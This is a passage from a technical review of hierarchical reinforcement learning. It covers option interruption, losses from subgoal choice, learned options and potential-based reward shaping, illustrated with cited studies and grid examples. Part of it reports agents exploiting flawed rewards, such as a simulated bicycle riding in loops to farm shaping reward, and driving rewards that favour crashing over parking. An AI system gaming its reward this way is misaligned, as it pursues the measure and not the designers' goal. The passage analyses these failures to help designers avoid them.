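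Interruption also makes the behaviour harder to predict. If options always run to completion, the designer knows that the robot will visit every landmark it sets out for and that the weight will stand still at position 1. With interruption, neither is certain, because the learned values can override each option's termination condition, as they did when Dietterich's taxi returned to Root after every action.

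The designer can compromise by requiring some options to finish and giving up part of the improvement from interruption. The interruption theorem still holds when the agent doesn't switch everywhere it could.

### Two losses from finishing every subtask

The landmark robot learned its values on the assumption that it would finish every option, but it didn't finish them all when it acted. It might have done better still if it had learned values for the way it would actually behave. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) separates these two sources of loss. Execution loss comes from finishing every subtask when the agent is in use, and policy loss comes from having trained the agent as though it would finish them.

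They illustrate this with a robot that has to get from the bottom of a grid to the top left corner, at a cost of 1 per move. Obstacles fill the middle, leaving a corridor on each side. The goal is 12 moves away by the left corridor and 14 by the right. The bottom corner of each corridor has a 50% chance of moving the robot further along at no cost. The left corner moves it up two cells, and the right corner moves it to the top right corner, five moves from the goal.

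The robot's subtasks are to reach cells exactly five moves away, counted as if there were no obstacles. There are always two such cells to choose from. Liu and Jing calculated the returns for two ways of training the robot's choice of subtask and two ways of running it:

| | Finishes every subtask when in use | Reconsiders after every move when in use |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to finish every subtask | −12 | −11 |
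| Trained to reconsider after every move | −14 | −8 |

A robot trained to finish its subtasks goes left. Its first target is the cell just above the bottom left corner. If the corner makes it jump up two cells, it overshoots the target by one and has to go back down to it before heading up again, so it needs 12 moves whether or not the jump happens. If it may reconsider, it carries on upwards after a jump and saves two moves. The jump happens half the time, so the execution loss, which is the average saving from reconsidering, is 1 move.

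The robot trained to reconsider goes right and reaches the bottom right corner in one move. If the corner doesn't move it to the top, it steps up one cell and back down to try again. On average it needs one such retry, which takes two moves, and the last stretch takes five. The total is 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 moves, a further reduction of 3. These 3 moves are the policy loss, which reconsidering alone couldn't recover because the first robot had learned to go left, away from the better shortcut.

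The worst result, −14, comes from a robot that was trained to reconsider but has to finish its subtasks. It goes right with a target halfway up the corridor. If the jump takes it to the top, it walks back down to its target and then up again. A designer who makes such a robot finish its subtasks, perhaps to make it more predictable, can therefore end up with a worse robot than one trained to finish them from the start.

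The identity for lost value counts the whole difference of 4 between −8 and −12 as loss due to the constraint. Liu and Jing show that changing how the robot runs recovers 1 of the 4, and that recovering the other 3 requires different training.

The robot that finishes its subtasks takes those four extra moves, but its behaviour is easier to predict. It makes decisions in only five cells, so it has 32 possible policies, only two of which ever reach the goal. The best policy always takes exactly 12 moves. The robot that reconsiders takes six moves half the time, but its runs have no maximum length, and about one in sixteen takes more than 12. It also steps back and forth in a corner, which an observer could easily mistake for a fault.

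### When reconsidering makes things worse

Liu and Jing prove that reconsidering which subtask to pursue after every move is at least as good as finishing every subtask, if the policy for choosing subtasks is optimal for the way it was trained and the hierarchy meets a compatibility condition. A two-level hierarchy, such as options and the single actions they use, meets this condition. A deeper hierarchy meets it if the top task can directly call everything that the tasks below it can call.

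Suppose a delivery robot has three levels of tasks. The top task is to deliver a parcel quickly, and it can call the subtask "cross the building", which favours quiet routes and chooses between a short corridor and a long one. The subtask picks the short corridor while it is empty, but then people arrive. A robot that finishes its subtasks continues down the short corridor and delivers the parcel quickly. A robot that reconsiders from the top calls "cross the building" again, which now chooses the long corridor and delays the parcel. Reconsidering would do no harm if the top task could call the short corridor directly.

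The guarantee also doesn't cover agents that are still learning. Liu and Jing warn that reconsidering can make an agent perform worse if its high-level policy is far from optimal.

Their main experiments used the four rooms and Option-Critic, a program that learns its own options. They compared agents that finished every option, the same agents reconsidering after every move, and agents trained to reconsider. The last group still finished their options while gathering experience, because this helps them explore. However, they updated their high-level values as if they would choose again after every move. The table gives the average number of steps to the goal when each move had a one-in-three chance of triggering a random event.

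| Random event | Options | Finishes options | Reconsiders | Trained to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip to a neighbouring cell | 4 | 48.8 | 41.8 | 16.5 |
| Slip to a neighbouring cell | 8 | 28.9 | 23.4 | 16.8 |
| Jump to a random cell | 4 | 138.4 | 110.2 | 72.7 |
| Jump to a random cell | 8 | 131.3 | 104.8 | 69.1 |

The order was the same in all twelve settings tested, although results varied widely between agents, especially with four options. The changed training also affected what the options learned, whereas the theory assumes they stay the same, so the last column doesn't measure policy loss alone.

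Liu and Jing also tested a simulated four-legged robot that sets itself subgoals. In a version where the robot was occasionally moved to a random place, reconsidering raised its success rate from 49% to 72%. In one recorded run, the robot that had to finish its subtask barely moved for 13 steps after such a move because it was still trying to reach a subgoal that was now far away. In three tasks without these random moves, where the robot had less reason to change course, the gain was only two or three percentage points.

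### When the agent writes its own options

Hallway options do what their designer intended because the designer wrote them. Many recent systems learn their options instead. *Discovering Temporal Structure* calls this problem option discovery, which means automatically constructing each option's start set, policy and termination condition. In Option-Critic, which Bacon, Harb and Precup introduced in 2017, the designer chooses only the number of options. The program adjusts their policies and termination conditions, and how it chooses between them, to increase the task's reward.

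This process does not require the options to be recognisable skills. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes two ways they can degenerate if the settings are wrong. They may shrink until each lasts a single action, or one option may grow until it covers the whole task. In both cases, the agent reverts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

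Option-Critic may perform well without learning useful skills. In the four rooms, it reaches the goal faster the more options it has, but *When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) found almost the same improvement when every option was forced to end after one step, so that none could be a skill in any ordinary sense. With these one-step options, agents with one option needed about 963 steps and agents with eight needed about 122. With the learned termination conditions, the figures were 963 and 117.

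The extra options compensated for a fault in the learning. Option-Critic's standard settings make each option react so strongly to early experience that it often settles on the first action that looks good in a state and never tries another. In about three fifths of the states, a typical option therefore ended up with an action that no optimal policy would take. Adding options reduced the probability that all of them were wrong in the same state from 59% with one option to 4% with eight, but it didn't improve any individual option.

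Liu and Jing then repaired the fault directly by copying each agent halfway through training and letting the copy take a random action 10% of the time. Agents with a single option needed 55 steps on average, compared with 307 without the change, and all 350 copies improved. With eight options, the same change made the agents slightly worse. The agent with eight options had learned eight poor versions of one behaviour, but a designer who had seen eight options beat one could easily have concluded that it had learned eight different skills.

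The results of the two papers by Liu and Jing conflict on one point. In *When Do Options Help?*, agents with eight options did better if every option ended after one step than if they learned when to end it. In the later paper, agents that chose again after every move from the start of training did badly, also with eight options in the four rooms. It is unclear why the results differ, so it is uncertain whether finishing options helps Option-Critic explore.

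Learned options can also differ from one training run to the next. In *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learned four options from demonstrations of a task that involved making a hammer. The options specialised, and the agent used some mainly at particular stages of the task. But when the researchers repeated the process with different random seeds, they got quite different options, because many sets fitted the demonstrations equally well. A designer could describe what each option in one set does, but couldn't expect the description to hold for the next set.

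Other methods look for options without using the task's reward. The agent in *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (2026) looks for features that make a situation new and learns options that produce them. Some of the resulting subgoals were useless, such as those that depended on the movements of enemies the agent couldn't control.

*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) introduces Wayfarer, an agent designed to avoid this trap. Wayfarer learns features of the game that change slowly during play. Such features tend to distinguish regions with few connections between them. For each feature, it learns one option that increases it and another that decreases it. Some slow features, such as a countdown timer, change regardless of what the player does, so Wayfarer concentrates on features that help it work out which actions it took. On a set of ten especially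 hard Atari games, it achieved the best results of any agent trained on a single stream of experience, with some of the largest gains in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are rare.

Wayfarer succeeds even though its options change. Its features change as it sees more of the game, and the options change with them, so a behaviour that once earned rewards may no longer be available through the same option. Wayfarer handles this by learning the values of single steps from the experience its options produce. Lintunen and Machado observed that it seems to choose options more often at the edge of explored territory and single steps more often in familiar regions. Someone who inspected its options would therefore learn something about how it explores, but much less about how it plays the parts of the game it has mastered.

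## How much is lost through the choice of subgoals

A designer often can't tell what a learned option is for. A subgoal is easier to understand because it describes a situation the agent should bring about, such as being at a certain position with the gripper closed. Many agents now have two levels that communicate through subgoals. Every k steps, an upper policy sets a subgoal, and a lower policy tries to reach it over the next k steps. The upper policy learns from the task's reward, summed over those k steps. The lower policy learns only from a pseudo-reward that increases as the agent gets closer to the subgoal.

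The designer constrains the agent by choosing which subgoals it can express. If a subgoal is a pair of map coordinates, the upper policy can send a robot to its charging station but can't make it arrive slowly or with its arm folded. Limiting the subgoals doesn't forbid actions, however. If the designer leaves a staircase out of the subgoals, the robot will never be sent there, but the lower policy may still cross it on the way to somewhere else.

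### A bound on the lost value

Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much value an agent can lose because its subgoals don't express every useful behaviour. They measure the loss in the worst starting state:

loss = max over states s of [ V*(s) − V*(permitted)(s) ]

The loss from the choice of subgoals is the first bracket of the identity for lost value. V*(permitted) is the value of the best upper policy, given the available subgoals and how the lower policy responds to them. V* is the value of an agent that can choose any k-step behaviour.

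To bound the loss, take any state and any behaviour that the robot could follow for k steps, and find the subgoal whose pursuit has the most similar effect. Let dⱼ be the total variation distance between the two results after j steps, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. It is 0 if the robot is equally likely to be in each state either way, and 1 if the two results never coincide. A weighted average combines the k distances:

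ε(s, behaviour) = (1 − γ)(d₁ + γ d₂ + … + γᵏ⁻² dₖ₋₁) + γᵏ⁻¹ dₖ

The last distance has extra weight because everything after step k depends on where the robot is by then. If ε is the largest of these averages over all states and behaviours, and R_max is the largest reward or penalty in any state, the bound simplifies to

loss ≤ 2 γ R_max ε / [ (1 − γ)(1 − γᵏ) ]

If every behaviour has a subgoal that reproduces its effect, ε is 0 and nothing is lost through the choice of subgoals. The lower policy can use different actions from the behaviour, as long as they have the same effect.

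The bound requires rewards that depend only on the state, and a good match for every behaviour in every state, including behaviours that a good policy would never use. Suppose that in the ten-cell room k is 1, γ is 0.9, and the designer leaves out one subgoal, "outside the near door". The true loss is at most 2.7, in the cell beneath that door, where the robot now has to make four moves to the far door instead of one to the near door. But going through the door and staying in the room never give the same result, so ε is 1 and the bound is 1,800, even though nothing in this room is worth more than 10. The bound would still be 1,800 if the near door led to an empty cupboard and the true loss were zero.

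For k = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound improves on the obvious limit, 2 R_max / (1 − γ), only if ε is below about 0.11. The bound is conservative, but it holds for any task with rewards of magnitude at most R_max, because ε doesn't depend on the reward. A designer could therefore, in principle, check a set of subgoals before deciding what the robot will use them for.

Nachum and colleagues used a version of the bound to train the function that turns states into subgoals, and their agents outperformed existing methods on several simulated control tasks. The training averages over the agent's past experience, but the theorem requires a bound on the worst case over everything the agent could do, so the guarantee doesn't fully apply to the trained function.

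They also treat a subgoal as a label for whatever behaviour it triggers. If the subgoal "north corner" reliably sent the robot south, and "south corner" sent it north, the bound could still be zero, since the upper policy would learn to use the labels the wrong way round. A low bound therefore doesn't mean that a designer can tell from the agent's subgoals where it will go.

### Two exits and a shortcut

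Even an agent that always reaches its subgoals may earn only half of what it could. Chua, Lei and Lee (2021), in *Provable Hierarchy-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, construct a room where this happens. Suppose a robot has H = 100 steps and starts midway between two exits, each 50 steps away. Once it reaches either exit, it earns 1 for every remaining step. Walking is completely reliable. A shortcut next to the start takes two steps and leads to each exit with probability 1/2.

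The best policy is to take the shortcut, which earns 98. It doesn't matter which exit the robot gets, because both are equally good. But the upper policy can set only two subgoals, "left exit" and "right exit". Whichever it sets, the robot walks there in 50 steps and earns 50. In general, the best policy earns nearly H and the two-level agent earns about H/2, so the loss grows with the length of the task.

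Each skill is the best way to reach its own exit. A robot heading for the left exit should avoid the shortcut, because half the time it would come out on the right and have to walk 100 steps back. The shortcut would take 2 + ½ × 100 = 52 steps on average, against 50 for walking. The loss arises because the best policy for the task does not aim for either exit in particular.

Reconsidering the subgoal after every step helped the landmark robot, but it would make no difference here. Neither skill ever enters the shortcut, so switching between them can't lead the robot into it. Reconsidering would help in another example from Chua and colleagues, where an agent loses just as much by sticking to an exit it has narrowly missed.

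The designer of the two-exit room could solve the problem by adding the subgoal "either exit". Dietterich defined his subtask "leave the room" this way, and it caused the loss in his two-room maze because one door was much better than the other. Whether to name the exits separately or together depends on what lies beyond them, which the designer may not know.

Chua and colleagues also prove that the loss is small if the task's rewards lie at exits or inside one final room, each skill takes a fairly predictable time, and its average time is close to the shortest possible with luck. The two-exit room falls far short of the last condition, because the average is 50 steps and the shortest possible time is 2. If nothing inside the rooms happens by chance, the two times are equal and perfect skills cause no loss.

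When the conditions hold, the restriction can greatly reduce how much an agent has to learn. In one family of tasks, an agent reaches the exits by making W successive two-way choices, and one path through this tree is slightly more likely to succeed than the rest. An agent that already has the skill of reaching the exits only has to learn which exit gives reward. For an agent without that skill, the reward lost during learning grows in proportion to 2^(W/2), so adding ten choices multiplies the loss by 32.

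### Subgoals within reach

An upper policy that can choose any state as a subgoal has a great many to try, and most are too far away to reach in k steps. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, proved that in a world without chance events, the designer can remove all the subgoals that are more than k steps away without any loss. The proof replaces each distant subgoal with a nearer one:

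1. Suppose the upper policy picks a subgoal n steps away, with n greater than k. Take a shortest path to it, and call the states along it s₀, s₁, …, sₙ.
2. The first k steps of this path are also a shortest path to sₖ. If there were a quicker way to sₖ, there would be a quicker way to sₙ too.
3. A lower policy that always takes a shortest path therefore makes the same k moves towards sₖ as towards sₙ, provided it breaks ties in the same way.
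4. After k steps the upper policy chooses again, so the rest of the path to sₙ never mattered.

In the ten-cell room with k = 2, the near door is three moves from the start. The upper policy can instead set the cell beneath the door as the subgoal, and the robot makes the same two moves as it would toward the door. Only 6 of the 13 possible subgoals, counting cells and doors, are within two moves of the start, so the upper policy has fewer than half as many to try.

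The proof relies on determinism when it treats sₖ as the only state the robot can be in after k steps. In a slippery world the robot could be in any of several states, and no single one can replace the distant subgoal. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adjacency Constraint for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, address this by letting the upper policy choose at random. If pursuing the distant subgoal would take the robot to A or B with equal probability, the upper policy sets A or B as the subgoal with equal probability. But the robot may also slip on the way to A, so the final probabilities are slightly different from those under the distant subgoal.

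The transition mismatch rate, μ, is the largest such change in the probability of ending up in any one state. If the reward for k steps depends only on where they start and end, and each step earns between 0 and R_max, the bound in the 2021 paper simplifies to

loss ≤ μ k R_max / [ 2 (1 − γ)² ]

In a deterministic world, μ and the loss are both 0. Otherwise, the bound is useful only if the robot is very reliable. With γ = 0.99, the bound is lower than the highest possible value only if μ is below 0.02.

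Both results compare the restricted agent with a two-level agent that can use any subgoal, not with the best possible policy. If the shortest path to a subgoal leads through a puddle that damages the robot, the lower policy takes that path because its pseudo-reward depends only on the distance to the subgoal. Removing distant subgoals doesn't change the resulting loss.

In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained a network to estimate which subgoals were within k steps and penalized the upper policy for choosing others, so it could still choose distant subgoals. In four of five tasks, the agent learned faster and achieved better final results than all the other methods tested, and in the fifth it matched the best of them. The grid worlds replaced a quarter of the agent's moves with random ones, and adding noise to the position of a simulated four-legged robot hardly affected its final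 performance. Moderate randomness therefore seems to do much less harm than the bound allows.

### A coordinate that is always zero

Designers can also make the opposite mistake and allow subgoals that make no sense. In *Hierarchical Policy Learning Is Sensitive to Goal Space Design*, Dwiel, Candadai and colleagues (2019) started with a simulated robot arm for which positions in three coordinates worked well as subgoals. They then corrupted these coordinates in several ways and compared a two-level agent with a one-level agent that received only the final goal.

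Dwiel and colleagues rotated two of the axes by 45 degrees, which had no effect on either agent. Adding a little noise slowed the one-level agent but had almost no effect on the two-level one. Then they added a fourth coordinate that was always zero. The one-level agent learned as before, but the two-level agent, which had previously needed 10 rounds of training, still hadn't learned the task after 100.

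They think the upper policy failed to learn which subgoals were possible. It could set the fourth coordinate to any value in its range, but the arm could never change that coordinate, so most of its subgoals were unreachable. Penalizing unreachable subgoals didn't solve the problem, nor did training the upper policy as if it had chosen the positions the arm reached.

Adding the extra coordinate ruled out no policies, because the upper policy could always have set it to zero. The whole loss was therefore the gap in value between the best permitted policy and the learned one, V*(permitted) − V(learned), which is the second bracket of the identity. A bound like Nachum's would not have shown this loss.

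### Subgoals from people and language models

The 2019 test with the arm used artificial errors. More recent studies have looked at subgoals that people or language models wrote for real use. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* placed subgoals by hand at the doorways of a four-room maze, where most designers would put them. Robots with these subgoals needed about 350,000 steps to learn a route of 43 moves. Robots that learned when to end each option needed about 164,000 steps to learn a route of 32 moves.

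The researchers conclude that the algorithm divides the task better than a person does. But there were only five runs of each kind, and the result may instead reflect how long the robots had to keep to one option, since the hand-placed subgoals let them switch at only a few points. In a separate test by the same researchers, robots learned in about 113,000 steps when their options lasted about 5 steps, but needed over 400,000 when their options lasted 24 steps or more.

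*SCOPE* (Lu, Seshadri and Suleman, 2025) tested subgoals from a language model in TextCraft, a text game in which the player gathers materials and crafts an item from them. From 50 example games, the language model wrote a short program that splits any game into subgoals, such as "have six birch planks". A small two-level agent learned from these subgoals, and its upper policy then improved on them by trial and error.

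| Subgoals | Share of tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Written by hand | 0.58 |
| From the language model | 0.56 |
| None | 0.28 |
| Written by hand, in a fixed sequence | 0.24 |
| From the language model, with 25% of item names swapped | 0.09 |
| From the language model, with all item names swapped | 0.02 |

The language model's subgoals were harder to understand than the hand-written ones but worked about as well. Swapping a quarter of the item names, however, made the agent perform much worse than it did with no subgoals, presumably because it spent its limited steps on things the recipe didn't need. Errors also add up, since a task requires several subgoals in a row.

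Even correct subgoals helped little in a fixed sequence, because the plan couldn't change when the lower policy failed at one of them. An upper policy that could learn found easier subgoals that the lower policy could reach. This more than doubled the success rate, but it also means the designer's original list doesn't show which subgoals the trained agent will use.

Language models don't always propose the subgoals a person would. An audit in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) compared plans from Qwen-2.5, a small model from 2024, with hand-written plans for 20 grid-world tasks. The model's plans covered just over half of the hand-written subgoals and added about five others per plan, such as turning to face a wall. The audit matched subgoals by shared words, so it may have missed some with the same meaning. It also didn't test whether the additions harmed learning.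 In *STO-RL* (2026), four newer models planned routes through a maze. Some of their subgoals led towards dead ends, but the subgoals were mostly in the right order and the agents still performed well.

Studies disagree about whether subgoals are the main cause of failure. *Multi²* (2026) attributes only 2 of 54 failures on familiar household tasks to bad subgoals, and 4 of 68 on unfamiliar ones. In most of the others, the lower level carried out a reasonable subgoal badly. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), the planner was the weaker part. The lower level pushed a block into place 73% of the time when its subgoals were real future states from recorded runs, but the planner's own subgoals were vague and often unreachable. The planner judged a plan only by how good its predicted final state looked, so nothing kept the steps in between realistic. The household agent's subgoals came from a language model,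 which may explain why they were more sensible.

A good subgoal also needs a reliable test of whether the agent has reached it. In *LADDER* (2026), a set of long tasks for robot arms, systems that didn't check their progress failed at 33% to 43% of subgoals because they moved on too early and never came back. Systems that did check tended to keep retrying an early subgoal until they had no time left for the later ones.

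## Reward shaping: advice that leaves every policy available

In reward shaping, unlike with pseudo-rewards, the designer adds to the task's own reward, usually to speed up learning when that reward is rare. But a careless addition can change what the agent learns to do.

### A bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. When they rewarded it for getting closer to the goal but didn't penalize it for moving away, it learned to ride in a loop, earning rewards on the part that led towards the goal.

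The same thing can happen in the ten-cell room. Suppose the robot earns an extra 1 for each move towards the near door and 0 for each move away from it. A step back followed by a step forward leaves the robot where it was and earns 1, and the robot can repeat this forever. In the cell beneath the door, it has these two options:

- Leaving through the door is worth 10 + 1 = 11.
- Stepping back and forth forever is worth γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …, which equals γ / (1 − γ²).

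With γ = 0.9, the loop is worth only 4.7, so the robot should leave the room. With γ = 0.99, the loop is worth about 50, so the best policy is never to leave.

### Rewards that cancel out

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to add rewards without changing the best policy. The designer gives every state s a score, called its potential Φ(s), which might reflect how close the state is to the goal. The added reward for a move from s to s′ is

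F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent therefore gains by moving to a state with a higher potential and loses by going back. To see why this is safe, add up the extra rewards over T moves, discounting each one:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. If the run never ends, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero, as long as the potentials are bounded. If the run ends, the term is zero, provided the designer gave every end state a potential of 0. In both cases the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of added reward preserves the best policy in every problem.

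Suppose the start has a potential of 0, the next cell 1, the cell beneath the near door 2, and the doors 0. With γ = 0.9, a step right from the start earns 0.9 and the step back earns −1, which discounting reduces to −0.9. The loop therefore earns a total of 0 instead of the 1 it earned before.

Stepping back and forth forever from the cell beneath the door is worth −2, because that cell has a potential above 0. Leaving from there is worth 10 − 2 = 8, so leaving is still better by 10, the same margin as without shaping.

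The rule about end states is easy to break because a designer may naturally give the goal the highest potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) stresses that the guarantee depends on this rule when runs have finite length. If the designer of the room gave the small door a potential of 10, the value of the route through it would rise by 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, from 3.6 to 11.7. This would exceed the near door's value of 8.1, so the robot would learn to use the wrong door.

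### Advice that experience overwrites

Potential-based shaping can make an agent learn faster, but it doesn't change which policy is best or rule any policy out. In the identity for lost value, the loss due to the constraint is therefore zero, and shaping can affect only the loss from incomplete learning. If the near door opens onto a staircase that would wreck the robot, and the task's reward doesn't include the damage, no choice of potentials will keep a fully trained robot away from the staircase. The designer has to forbid the move or add the damage to the task's reward.

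Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that this kind of shaping has the same effect as starting the agent with different Q-values. The gap that Q-learning closes at each update, with the shaping reward included, can be rearranged:

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) = r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

The right-hand side is the ordinary update for a table in which every entry for state s is higher by Φ(s). An agent that starts with zeros and receives shaping rewards therefore learns exactly what an unshaped agent would learn if its entries started at Φ(s). The potential is a first guess at the value of each state, and experience gradually replaces it.

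The ideal guess is V*, the value under the best policy, though a designer who knew V* would not need a learning agent. In the ten-cell room, the start is worth 8.1 and the cell to its right is worth 9, so a step right would earn 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0. A step down leads to a cell worth 7.3 and would earn about −1.5, so the robot could recognise a mistake after a single move. The notes *Reward Shaping* point out that with this potential the remaining problem has a value of zero everywhere, and they trace the underlying result back to Porteus in 1975.

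With a rougher guess, the benefit depends on the initial Q-values and the size of the task's own rewards, which have little to do with the advice, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) show in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot moves from a cell with a potential of 10 to a better one with a potential of 11. The added reward is 0.9 × 11 − 10 = −0.1. If the Q-table started at zero, the robot now rates this good move below every move it hasn't tried.

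### A plan as a source of advice

Designers often know roughly what an agent should do but not what each state is worth. *Plan-based Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning* (Grzes and Kudenko, 2008) derives a potential from a plan. Its robot moves through a maze of rooms and halls with six flags, and receives a reward at the exit proportional to the number of flags collected. The run ends at the exit, so the robot can easily learn to take just one flag and leave.

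The designer gives a planner the connections between rooms and the flags in each room. The planner produces a list of 16 steps, such as "move to room C" and "take flag C", and the potential is the number of steps completed. If the robot leaves the plan, it generally keeps the potential of the last step it reached. Resetting the potential to zero would have discouraged it from looking for a better solution.

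In all ten runs without shaping, robots that learned with SARSA took a single flag and left. The only SARSA robots that learned to collect all six flags had a potential based on the plan, and they didn't do so in every run. All these robots had the same best policy in theory, but the advice had a large effect on what they learned because training ended long before the guarantee could matter.

Grzes and Kudenko also tried a potential that estimated the value of every combination of room and collected flags, so that it rose along many routes to the exit. With SARSA, this more complete advice worked worse than the plan and even worse than counting flags. In one run, the robot visited 202 of these combinations, compared with 106 for the robot with the plan. Grzes and Kudenko think it spread its practice over too many long routes and settled on the short route with one flag before it had learned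 any of the long ones well.

They then gave the planner faulty information. The table compares SARSA with DynaQ, which also learns a model of the maze and practises on simulated moves. All the robots had plan-based shaping.

| Fault | SARSA | DynaQ |
|---|---|---|
| The plan misses a door and takes a detour | Learned to use the door | Learned to use the door |
| The plan uses a door that doesn't exist | Failed badly | Came close to the best policy |
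| The plan leaves out a flag | Did no better than the plan | Did better than the plan |
| The plan collects the flags in an inefficient order | Did no better than the plan | Did better only if the potential also counted flags |

Leaving the door out of the plan did no harm because going through it took the robot from step 6 of the plan to step 9, which earned a large shaping reward. Learning corrected the other faults only when the algorithm made good use of its experience. The theorem guarantees that a robot with a bad plan can still learn the best policy, but not that it will do so in a reasonable time.

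### Robots that correct the plan

Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko, in *Overcoming incorrect knowledge in plan-based reward shaping* (2016), let the robot repair the plan. They used the same kind of maze, but the plan included flags that didn't exist. The robot checks its information as follows:

1. It records how often it finds each flag in the plan. If the ratio of successes to failures falls below 0.3, it marks the flag as doubtful.
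2. The next time it enters the room where that flag should be, it stops learning and searches the room, trying every move from every square once.
3. If it doesn't find the flag, it deletes the flag from its information and has the planner make a new plan.

Robots that couldn't revise the plan did worse than they could have for all 50,000 episodes of the experiment. After a few hundred episodes, robots that could revise it did as well as robots with a correct plan. But the method has been shown to work only for non-existent flags, and its search relies on a simulator that can return the robot to an earlier position.

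A faulty constraint is harder to correct than faulty shaping advice. In the six-row grid with the wall along the bottom edge, the right-or-down robot could never find out that going up would have worked. If the designer had expressed the same preference as a potential that rises to the right and downwards, the robot could still try going up, and the mistake would reduce its performance only while its learning was incomplete.

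The advantage can be small in practice, as the robots that spent 50,000 episodes with a faulty plan show. To repair the plan, the robot also had to search the room and find that a flag was missing. A constraint that kept it out of the room would have prevented this.

### What students wrote in 45 minutes

All these potentials came from specialists. In *Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning*, Rosenfeld, Cohen and colleagues (2018) studied how other people use such methods. They recruited three experts and 48 computer science students with little experience of reinforcement learning. The tasks were a simple football game, a pursuit game and a version of Super Mario.

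In the pursuit and Mario games, each student tried three ways of speeding up Q-learning, with 45 minutes for each. One was reward shaping. Another was simplifying the state description so that the agent treated some states as the same. In the third, the student specified which situations and actions were similar, and the agent applied part of what it learned about one to the others. Sixteen students worked on each game. The table shows how many produced an agent that beat plain Q-learning, either on average during training or at the end.

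| Method | Pursuit | Mario |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | 15 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Similarities | 14 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| Simplified states | 11 of 16 | 6 of 16 |

Shaping worked very well in the pursuit game, in which two predators chase a prey. Agents with shaping took an average of 45 turns to catch the prey during training, compared with 144 for plain Q-learning. Most students simply rewarded the predators for moving towards the prey. Students found shaping the least mentally demanding of the three methods. But the few flawed agents in this game, across all methods, scored between 4 and 120 times worse than plain Q-learning.

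The obvious equivalent in the Mario game, rewarding Mario for moving right towards the princess, doesn't work well because he also has to avoid enemies and gaps and collect coins. Rosenfeld and colleagues blame the time limit for most of the failures. Each test took up to half a minute, compared with a few seconds in the pursuit game, and the students said they could have improved their agents with more time. The expert who worked on the Mario game also needed much longer for it than for the others.

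We learn less about shaping from the football game, because Rosenfeld and colleagues supplied a potential-based reward themselves and the students worked only on the other two methods. The study shows that programmers find shaping natural and can get it badly wrong on a complicated task, but it didn't include hierarchies, partial programs or forbidden actions, so we can't tell whether they would have done better by writing a restriction.

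### Driving rewards that prefer a crash

Experienced researchers make similar mistakes. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and judged that at least 13 used shaped rewards. These encouraged habits such as staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight or not changing lanes. The habits usually go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

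Knox and colleagues examined eight of the 13 papers more closely. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping might change the best policy. Without that separation, a designer can't apply the theorem, because it is unclear which task the shaping should leave unchanged.

In one test, Knox and colleagues checked whether a reward function gives a higher total to a car that stays parked than to one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Suppose a car earns 1 per kilometre on a 100-kilometre trip and loses 20 for a crash. Crashing halfway gives it 50 − 20 = 30 and staying parked gives it 0, so the reward function favours the crash. Of the nine published reward functions they could test, seven had this fault.

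A harder test measures how much risk the reward accepts. If the penalty in the example is 60, a crash halfway is worth −10 and a completed trip is worth 100. Driving is as good as staying parked when the probability p of a safe arrival satisfies

100p − 10(1 − p) = 0

This gives p = 1/11, so the reward favours driving even if ten trips out of eleven end in a crash. All nine published functions failed this test, because each favours driving even when crashes are more frequent than Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. Even the strictest of the nine favours driving at 4,666 times that estimated crash rate.

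These are faults in the rewards, and a car trained with one of these rewards won't necessarily crash that often. The researchers usually caught obvious problems by watching what their cars learned. In all eight cases where researchers described their design process to Knox and colleagues, they had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably. A reward tuned this way may work only with the learning algorithm, length of training and roads used for tuning.

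### Rewards written by language models

Designers can now ask a language model to write the shaping reward. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, tested this mainly in small grid worlds, using Claude Haiku 4.5. In DoorKey, the agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. In LavaGap, it has to get past lava. The table gives the average success rate over ten training runs.

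| Task | No shaping | Reward written in one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% |
| DoorKey, 5×5 grid | 99.8% | 85.3% |

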